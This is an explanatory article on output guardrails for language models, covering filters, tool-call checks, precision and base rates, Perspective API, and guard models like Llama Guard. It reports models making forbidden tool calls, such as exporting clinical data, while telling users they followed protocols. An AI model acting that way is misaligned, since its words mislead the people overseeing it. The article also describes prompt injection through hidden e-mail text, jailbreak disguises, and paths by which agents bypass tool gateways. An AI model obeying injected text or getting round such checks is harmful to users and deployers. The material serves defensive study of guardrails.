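# Output guardrails for deployed language models: content filters and limits on tool use

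## What an output guardrail does and how it is scored

An output guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block, change, redirect or hold what the model produces before it takes effect. Companies that build chatbots and assistants on language models (deployers) have written rules, called the policy, about what the product may say and do. The guardrail applies the policy to each answer or action. An answer that breaks the policy is off-policy even if nobody would find it offensive. For example, if a bank forbids investment advice, its chatbot goes off-policy when it recommends a share.

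*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia convening on openness and AI safety, describes safety classifiers, a guardrail on text, as widespread practice in most chat applications. Guardrails on actions become relevant once a deployer connects the model to e-mail, payments or files.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's support chatbot. The shop's application adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model, often after an input filter has checked the customer's message. Before showing the model's answer to the customer, the application passes it through an output filter, a guardrail that checks what the model has written. The filter can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, or it can be a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to label text as allowed or disallowed. If the answer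 passes, the application shows it to the customer.

In the notation of *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a model M generates an answer y to a prompt x, an output guardrail G turns y into y′ = G(y), and the user receives only y′. G runs after M has finished and does not change M, though some filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, check the answer while the model is still generating it. As *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out for a production system, a filter at the last checkpoint may still block a bad response after an attack has influenced the model.

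Now suppose the customer writes that a parcel never arrived, and the shop has connected the model to its refund software. What comes out of the model may then be a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps, which in the shop's case look like this:

1. The application sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools the model may use.
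2. The model returns a tool call, for instance a request to run a refund function with a certain order number and amount.
3. The application runs the refund code with those values.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or makes another tool call.

A model can only request a refund, and the application runs the code that pays it, so the deployer can put a check between the request and the payment. The check can verify that the order belongs to the customer and that the refund is no more than the customer paid. Tool mediation means checking each tool call in this way, outside the model and before execution.

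### Why not just train the model to behave?

*Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, distinguishes guardrails from training. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A guardrail acts at run time without changing them, so a deployer can update or replace it without retraining the model. Training improves average behavior but often struggles with malicious prompts and situations unlike the training data, and a guardrail is meant to catch the failures that remain.

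Output guardrails are also practical because many deployers rent a model they cannot retrain, and a hospital and a shop that rent the same model will want different rules.

If training reduces violations to one answer in 1,000 and a filter catches 90% of those, one answer in 10,000 reaches a user with a violation. This calculation assumes the filter works as well on the violations that remain after training as on violations in general, and an attacker who tunes a prompt against both training and the filter will break that assumption. The filter also can't replace training. It misses some violations, and a stock error message can't explain a refusal or offer an alternative, as a model can when it declines in its own words.

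### What happens to a flagged answer

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer and show a fixed message in its place. Google notes in its guidance for developers that most popular chatbots use a canned apology. According to the Columbia proceedings, users can find such a refusal unhelpful, and in some high-risk situations it can itself do harm. The obvious example is a person writing about suicide. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a Polish safety classifier designed so that a self-harm flag can bring up a crisis line instead of blocking the answer.

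A guardrail can also rewrite the answer, for example by masking an account number and letting the rest through. It can have the model regenerate the answer, which takes time and needs a limit on the number of attempts. It can also fall back to a less capable model to answer the flagged request, as Anthropic did in its Claude Fable 5 release.

A guardrail can also hold a tool call and ask a person to approve it. Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of a common standard (MCP) for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps the recommendation. It is worded as a "should", so an application can ignore it and still follow the standard. People who approve many tool calls a day may also stop reading what they are approving.

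Finally, a guardrail can log the flag and take no other action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested rules for tool calls in an "Observe" mode, which only recorded violations, and an "Enforce" mode, which blocked them. Logging doesn't prevent violations, but a false alarm then takes up a minute of a reviewer's time instead of leaving a customer without an answer, as a false block does. How many false alarms a deployer can tolerate depends on which of these responses the guardrail uses.

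### Scores, thresholds and four kinds of outcome

Many filters return a score. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier of the same name, built for reviewing logged conversations. The classifier gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and by default flags the message if any score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable text.

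Testing a filter requires a set of answers labeled by people or a trusted model. Each answer falls into one of four groups: violations the filter flags (true positives, TP), violations it misses (false negatives, FN), acceptable answers it flags (false positives, FP), and acceptable answers it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violating answers that the filter catches.
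- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged answers that really are violations.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 on a balanced test by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. But F1 describes a filter at only one threshold, and deployers change thresholds. On user requests, Ovalle and colleagues measured nearly equal F1 scores of 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a judge. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They attribute the gap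 to the way reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1. With few scores in between, a threshold high enough to meet the 5% limit also misses many real violations.

Better engineering could remove the errors altogether for some policies, but not for all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models able to produce any finite string, a guard that never errs in either direction is possible exactly when some algorithm can correctly decide whether any given output violates the policy. A ban on a fixed list of words meets that condition, but a ban on printing any program that would ever delete a file if run does not, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. The theorem does not show how often a real filter errs, which is what a deployer needs to know.

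### When violations are rare

Suppose a service sends out 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 violate the policy. Its filter has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of the violations and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable answers. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 8% (900 of 10,890). If the false positive rate were 0.05%, there would be about 500 false flags and precision would be about 64%.

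| | 1% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision on this traffic | 8% | 64% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| F1 on a test set that is half violations | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The bottom row shows the problem with choosing a filter by its benchmark F1 score. On a benchmark with equal numbers of violating and acceptable answers, the two filters' F1 scores differ by a hundredth of a point, so a buyer comparing them would see no reason to prefer either. In deployment, however, eleven of every twelve answers that one of them flags are acceptable, which makes it unusable for blocking despite its good F1 score.

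With base rate p (the share of all answers that violate), recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

For at least half the flags to be right, f has to stay below r·p / (1 − p), which is 0.09% in the example. Even the 5% limit in the Iris comparison is loose by that measure, since it would allow 49,950 false flags in the example. That number might be tolerable if flags only decide which logs to read first, but it is far too many if flags cut off answers.

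The real-world rate of violations varies a good deal. *TWGuard* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 7.2% in real-world Taiwanese data, and at that rate a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would reach a precision of 87%. The base rate also depends on the model. Better safety training makes violations rarer, which lowers the precision of an unchanged filter.

Wróbel and colleagues ran several safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish user prompts. These are inputs rather than outputs, but the scores are calculated the same way. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, flagged about 320 prompts, and human annotators agreed with 13.6% of the flags, judging by Llama Guard's own categories. The smaller version of Bielik Guard flagged 85 and was right on 77.7%. The annotators labeled only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the number of violations that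 all of them missed is unknown. Bielik Guard's higher precision may come with many missed violations, since the same model caught just 55.7% of a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime. *Baszta* (2026), a later paper on Polish classifiers, used a test set in which 43.7% of the items were harmful. It notes that broad detectors score well on sets like that but drop to single-digit precision on real traffic, and that both scores are correct for the traffic they were measured on.

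### From sentences to actions

The sentence "Forward the March payroll file to Dana" is harmless in a chat window, and a filter for hateful or dangerous text would have no reason to flag it. But a tool call that sends the file may reveal a whole company's salaries to a stranger. Whether it does harm depends on who Dana is, who asked and whether that person may see the file, and the sentence includes none of this information. An application can also discard a bad paragraph before anyone reads it, but it can't take back an e-mail once the function has run.

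How a model behaves in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for forbidden actions in fields such as pharmacy and finance. In one case, the model called the functions that pulled and exported clinical data while replying that it had to follow data protection protocols. A text filter would have correctly passed that reply. Even with safety reminders in the instructions, the six models produced 219 such cases. Blocking the calls did not reduce how often the models attempted them, so the check that blocked them had to work every time.

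Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found the same split in five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. These models are small or older, and the rates for current ones may well differ, but the result is a good reason to test a model's actions separately from its words.

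The request need not come from the user. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that a model mistakes for instructions. For example, a supplier's e-mail might contain a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the inbox to some address. The model receives instructions and the content it is processing as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such systems "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. It recommends relying more on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

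Fixed limits of this kind date back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles. Two of them recur throughout the work on tool-using models. One is least privilege, which means that each program and user gets only the access its task needs. An assistant that summarizes e-mail needs to read messages but not send them, and if it cannot send them, the hidden line in the supplier's message has no effect. However, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent (a model that acts through tools) typically has access to all its tools, even those the current task doesn't need.

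Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the idea to agents and stresses that the system must check every attempt, not only the first. For example, a customer's approval of one refund should not cover a second refund an hour later.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that access should be off by default, because people complain when a system wrongly refuses them and someone fixes it, while a system that wrongly permits access may go on doing so unnoticed. Most text filters instead let through whatever they do not flag, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could work otherwise. Tool calls, however, are few and structured enough for a deployer to list what is allowed and refuse the rest.

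Checking every action is hard because an agent that can run code can also act without an official tool call, for example by starting a background process or opening a network connection directly. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, counted 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect in the world. By their analysis, a basic gateway between the agent and its tool servers is certain to check only one of the 15, and five bypass every design they considered except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. Their experiments tested only four of the paths, so most of these findings come from reasoning about the designs rather than measurement.

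## Scoring toxicity with Perspective API

Perspective API is a free web service that scores text between 0 and 1 for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely a reader is to find the text rude or hurtful. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened it in 2017 to help newspapers manage their comment sections. Although it wasn't built for research on language models, it became the standard measure of toxicity in that field. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026.

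### From crowd labels to a score

Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the launch of Perspective API, describes a New York Times team that reviewed about 11,000 comments a day before posting them. Because this took so much work, the Times could open comments on only about 10% of its articles. With a score for each comment, moderators could sort the queue and deal with similar comments together.

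Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and published documents to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the score. Jigsaw gathered comments, some from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and paid crowd workers to rate them on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. It then trained a neural network to predict the label from the text. A new comment gets a high score if it resembles comments the workers called toxic. Separate scores cover severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

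Systems that work from a fixed vocabulary are easy to evade with misspellings and emojis. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe the single model Jigsaw built to address this, which reads text byte by byte, or nearly letter by letter. They trained it on 38 million labeled records in 18 languages (counting Hindi in Latin letters separately), though English made up far more of the data than any other language.

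Comment sites used the score cautiously. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents Talk, a commenting system with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored higher, Talk warned the commenter and gave them a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scored too high, Talk held it for a moderator to decide. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

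### From comments to model outputs

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) extended Perspective scoring from people's comments to text written by language models. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 range. They cut each sentence in half and had language models complete the first half 25 times. Perspective scored the completions, and any score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic completion for about half of the prompts that Perspective scored as non-toxic.

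The method spread quickly. *GLaM* (2021), which presents a Google language model, used the same prompts and scorer, as did HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks models from many companies. The program garak, which looks for weaknesses in language models, includes detectors that send a model's responses to Perspective. Developers also ran Perspective over training data and deleted what it flagged, so that models would train on less toxic text.

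*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for their own toxicity or hate-speech detectors to beat, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion in social science, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. The last three uses account for 140 papers, more than half the total. These papers relied on Perspective as their measuring instrument, so any error in its scores carried into their findings.

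An early check suggested that Perspective worked less well on model-written text than on web text. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop is a concern because dozens of papers would go on to use Perspective to grade models.

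### What the number means

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for this central role, and they see problems at each stage between the definition of toxicity and the final label of "toxic" or "not toxic".

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". But toxic posts can also keep people reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media sites after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. An insult may drive away its target and entertain everyone else, so whether it makes "someone" leave depends on the reader as much as on the text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people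 and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Merging ten ratings into one label hides this kind of disagreement.

The crowd workers also followed a looser definition of toxicity than the published one, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, counted a comment as toxic if it was rude or "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing a view. The network therefore learned from labels based on a broader definition than the published one.

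The workers rated each comment without the surrounding conversation, and the network also received only the comment. The missing context matters even more for a chatbot than for a comment section. "Yes, all of them" is a fine answer to a question about which vaccines a child needs but a vile one to a question about which immigrants are criminals, and a filter that receives only the answer gives it the same score in both cases. Adding context doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since one study in Jigsaw's list of research found that the surrounding conversation changed many human judgments but did not make classifiers more accurate.

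Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation did not mention. That is enough for most comments, but a chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs, and abuse past the limit would not have affected the score.

A score such as 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, gave the example "You are an idiot" and said a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that the text is toxic, which is a slightly different quantity. Hartmann and colleagues cite technical documentation showing that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix far from that of any real comment section.

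Suppose that 80% of the texts that score 0.8 in the balanced dataset are toxic, or four toxic texts for every harmless one. On a website where 2% of texts are toxic, harmless texts are 49 times as common as toxic ones. (Gehman and colleagues cite estimates of 0.1% to 3% for abusive content online.) If the website's toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced dataset, there will be four toxic texts for every 49 harmless ones among those that score 0.8, so a text with that score has about a 7.5% chance of being toxic.

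Most users turned the score into a yes or no. *RealToxicityPrompts* used a cut-off of 0.5, Talk used 0.8, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used 0.7 or another ad hoc figure without reporting it. A sentence that scores 0.6 therefore counts as toxic at the first cut-off but not at 0.7 or 0.8. No cut-off makes the score a good measure of something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Perspective was used to detect political incivility, as labeled by human coders, in tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

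### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, did not announce every update and gave users no way to call an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

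Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some of the largest increases were for prompts with compound or altered swear words that the older model had missed. Freezing the 2020 model would have preserved its errors, so the objection is to how Jigsaw updated it, replacing versions without numbering them or keeping the old ones available.

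Perspective API had no version numbers, so researchers compared scores that came from different versions of its model. HELM added language models over several months and scored each one when it arrived. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 in April 2023, less than six months after HELM opened, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them and the ranking changed in 24 places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved. These shifts partly reflect how fragile the ranking already was, since a difference of under two percentage points could move a model twelve places.

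Papers on making models less toxic often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers and ran only their own method through Perspective. Newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the comparison favored the new method. For one method, UDDIA, average worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same text was rescored a few months after publication.

The same drift affects deployers who use the score as an output filter. A deployer who kept a threshold of 0.5 from 2020 would have flagged about half as many of the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts by 2023, and might have attributed the apparent improvement to something other than the change in scoring.

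### Errors by group and language

The best-understood error is scoring harmless text as toxic because it contains words for identities. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. This happened because people often used "gay" as an insult in the training data, where the word appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier had few harmless examples to learn from. According to slides from Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82. Rieder and Skop note that outside researchers and activists found the same pattern in the public service soon after its launch.

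Dixon and colleagues fixed the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then wrote friendly and hateful sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", filled them with different identity terms, and measured how often a toxic example outscored a harmless one. This rose from 95.2% to 96.0% on the templates and barely changed on ordinary comments, from 96.0% to 95.9%. The fix took little work, but it covers only the words that someone thought to list.

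Dialect bias is harder to fix because the labels themselves can be wrong. Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that crowd workers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Adding more comments labeled by the same workers would only teach a classifier the same mistake.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of reducing GPT-2's toxicity, using public comments that Jigsaw had released with human labels. For three of the methods, they measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as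 high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With another method, GeDi, at its strongest setting, it was nearly 400 times as high.

The fourth method, a simple output filter, had GPT-2 write ten completions and returned the one that a toxicity classifier scored lowest. Crowd workers compared the completions from each method with those of unmodified GPT-2, and all four methods reduced quality more when the prompt was in African-American English. The completions tended to change the subject. This kind of filter doesn't change the model, but it can still give some users worse answers because it keeps discarding completions that match the way they write.

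Hartmann and colleagues list further errors in Perspective itself. It flagged too much writing by LGBTQ+ people, including reclaimed slurs, and missed hate that relied on background knowledge instead of offensive words. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes an outside test in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of posts that quoted or referred to hate speech to denounce it. A chatbot produces this kind of text when it explains why a slur is offensive.

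Perspective scored comparable text differently across languages. In a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. At any usual threshold, a filter would have blocked the English and passed the Hindi. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or how it chose the texts, so outsiders could measure these gaps but could not tell which of those choices had caused them.

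### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Each of these errors was harder to catch because researchers often used the same tool to build language models and to test them. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers labeled data with Perspective's scores, trained models or detoxification methods on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the result.

Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished model can hide Perspective's errors. Suppose a developer deletes every training document that Perspective flags, and Perspective wrongly flags a good deal of harmless African-American English. The finished model has seen little of the dialect and rarely writes it. Perspective then gives the model a low toxicity score, partly because the model avoids a way of writing that Perspective misjudges, and the developer concludes that the model is safer.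 The evaluation doesn't measure the harm to users who write in that dialect, and a less biased filter might even have led to a worse score. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors from training data.

Using Perspective both to filter a model's answers and to evaluate the filter is circular. A deployer who blocks every answer that Perspective scores above 0.5, then counts how many answers above 0.5 reached users, will find none, however much abuse gets through.

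How much this distorted the field's results is less certain. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative and that they have not measured its size. The human raters in the experiment by Xu and colleagues found that all four methods made GPT-2 less toxic, so the progress on toxicity was probably real. They also noticed the loss of quality in African-American English, which a toxicity score could not have shown. The obvious way to avoid the loop is to have people judge a sample of outputs, including some that the filter passed and some in the dialects and languages of the actual users. Even a small deployer can afford this.

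### Why researchers kept using it

Perspective was free, accepted raw text and returned scores in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw raised usage limits on request, so a university group could score millions of posts that it could never have paid people to read. Few alternatives covered as many languages. Once the best-known benchmarks depended on Perspective, researchers who chose another tool could not compare their results with anyone else's.

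Perspective was also unusually open for a commercial product. Jigsaw released about 2 million labeled comments from a defunct commenting platform, roughly 160,000 from Wikipedia, code for measuring bias, and many papers. Its staff published the "I am a gay man" failure, and Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this openness makes Perspective look bad next to closed competitors whose faults nobody can inspect, and that the volume of criticism does not prove Perspective was worse.

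*HateDay*, a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues, tested hate-speech detectors on a representative sample of one day's Twitter posts. Perspective performed very poorly but still beat the academic models. Anyone who switched from Perspective to one of those models because of Perspective's biases would have got a less accurate detector, and quite possibly one with similar biases, since academic classifiers also have trouble with African-American English.

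### The closure and what should replace it

In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone toxicity tool and because it wants to work on other problems. It offers no help with migration. Some users are already switching, and on a support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, the advice is to use a general-purpose language model instead. Others have kept using Perspective almost until the closure. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of a genre of romance games, still listed it among its detectors in September.

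After December 31, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a new one. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Researchers will be able to use the archive to test new classifiers against Perspective on those texts, but it won't include scores for the output of future models, so benchmarks that depend on live scores will stop working when the service shuts down.

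For a successor, Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements, most of them a direct answer to something that went wrong.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Number every version and record it with each result | Silent retraining |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that measure stops applying | Vague definition, use for other concepts |
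| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages as input | Scores for isolated text |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree | Scores normalized to a 50/50 dataset |
| Multilinguality | Test and publish accuracy for each language | Large gaps between languages |
| Independence | Stay free of any one company, and never grade models built from its own labels | One owner, circular evaluation |
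| Transparency | Publish the model, its training data and its labeling rules | Biases that outsiders could not trace |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and record their disagreements | One merged label per comment |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the fixes | Errors that went unnoticed |
| Sustainability | Draw money from several institutions | Closure when one funder left |

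They judge that no available classifier meets even the first two together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service also leaves users dependent on one company, which can change the model without changing its name.

Some of the requirements also conflict. A tool that considers who is speaking and to whom must collect personal data about both, often from the groups that harassers target most, and publishing details about the raters exposes them too. Funding is the other obstacle, because a classifier needs updates for new slang long after a research grant runs out. Meta set a precedent for handing over such a project in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues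 ask Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release its model versions and labeling guidelines before the service shuts down.

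## Sorting harms into categories with Llama Guard and its successors

Perspective scores text for rudeness, so polite instructions for building a bomb get a low score. Guard models such as Llama Guard cover a wider range of harms. They take the user's message (the prompt) and the model's answer, compare them with a list of forbidden categories (a harm taxonomy), and output "safe" or "unsafe". Many also output the category violated.

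### How to build a guard model

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and many later guard models follow its design. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools, including Perspective, enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish users' prompts from models' answers. Users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it, so prompts and answers need different checks.

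Llama Guard starts from a taxonomy of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A short description of each category defines what counts as a violation. For example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that does not link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

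To collect examples, they took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, discarded the original answers and had a Llama model write new ones, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which looks for ways to make models misbehave, labeled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labeled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories were very uneven, with 4,292 answers under criminal planning and only 96 under suicide and self-harm, which left about 24 self-harm answers in the test set.

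Finally, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to reply "safe" or "unsafe" and to name any violated categories on a second line. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list in the prompt and changed the correct reply to "safe". This taught the model to apply the listed categories instead of a general sense of what is harmful.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the one-word verdict also provides a score:

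score = P(first word is "unsafe" | category list, conversation).

A deployer can compare this score with a threshold, just as with Perspective.

One of the examples in *Llama Guard* is a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The check on that answer works like this:

1. The application sends Llama Guard the task (check the chatbot's answer), the numbered list of categories, the conversation and the required form of reply.
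2. Llama Guard computes the probability that its first word is "unsafe". Suppose it is 0.9.
3. It writes "unsafe" and, on the next line, "O3", the code for criminal planning.
4. The application compares 0.9 with its threshold of, say, 0.5 and blocks the answer.

If the application submits the user's question for checking instead, the correct verdict is "safe", since there is nothing wrong with asking. The correct verdict on the answer is also "safe" if the deployer removes criminal planning from the list and no other category covers theft.

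### From OpenAI's moderation service to ShieldGemma

Llama Guard built on earlier work at OpenAI. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind the company's moderation endpoint, a web service that returns a score for each category of harm. The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for three severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

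Their main difficulty was that violations are rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. They therefore had people label three groups of prompts: a random sample, prompts that the current classifier scored high, and prompts that it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. This found as many as 22 times more violations than random sampling. For self-harm, they also had GPT-3 write examples.

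The classifier had the same problem with identity words as Perspective. An early version confidently labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful. The researchers added 69,000 artificial sentences that attached insults either to groups of people or to objects such as a "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the group alone was enough to make a sentence hateful. On hateful content, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarizes precision over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

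OpenAI also published a test set of 1,680 labeled texts, which later papers use to compare guards on user prompts. The texts come from web pages and language models, so they may not resemble what people type into a chatbot. According to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), a newer version of the endpoint accepts images and covers more categories.

On Meta's own test answers, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.953, compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's service and 0.699 for Perspective. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847, so each of the two did better than the other on data labeled under its own policy. When Inan and colleagues added OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples of each to Llama Guard's instructions, without retraining it, its score on OpenAI's test set rose to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's service.

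WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in June 2024. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found that open guards did much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training. They collected disguises from real conversations and applied two to seven at a time to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a guard would not learn to treat every disguise as a sign of harm. Their full dataset has about 92,000 labeled examples in 13 categories. As a filter around a chatbot, WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

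WildGuard also detects whether an answer is a refusal, which matters when testing for excessive caution. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), instructions and a refusal are both harmless, so a safe-or-unsafe label would be the same for both.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters that cover only four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Google trained them mainly on synthetic data.

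Taxonomies have become broader. Llama Guard 2 and 3 support the taxonomy of the non-profit MLCommons (Kim, 2026, *Defensive M2S*). ExpGuard, a guard for specialized fields, uses 13 categories partly inspired by MLCommons. These include fraud, privacy violations, intellectual property, misinformation and unqualified professional advice, none of which had a category in the first Llama Guard.

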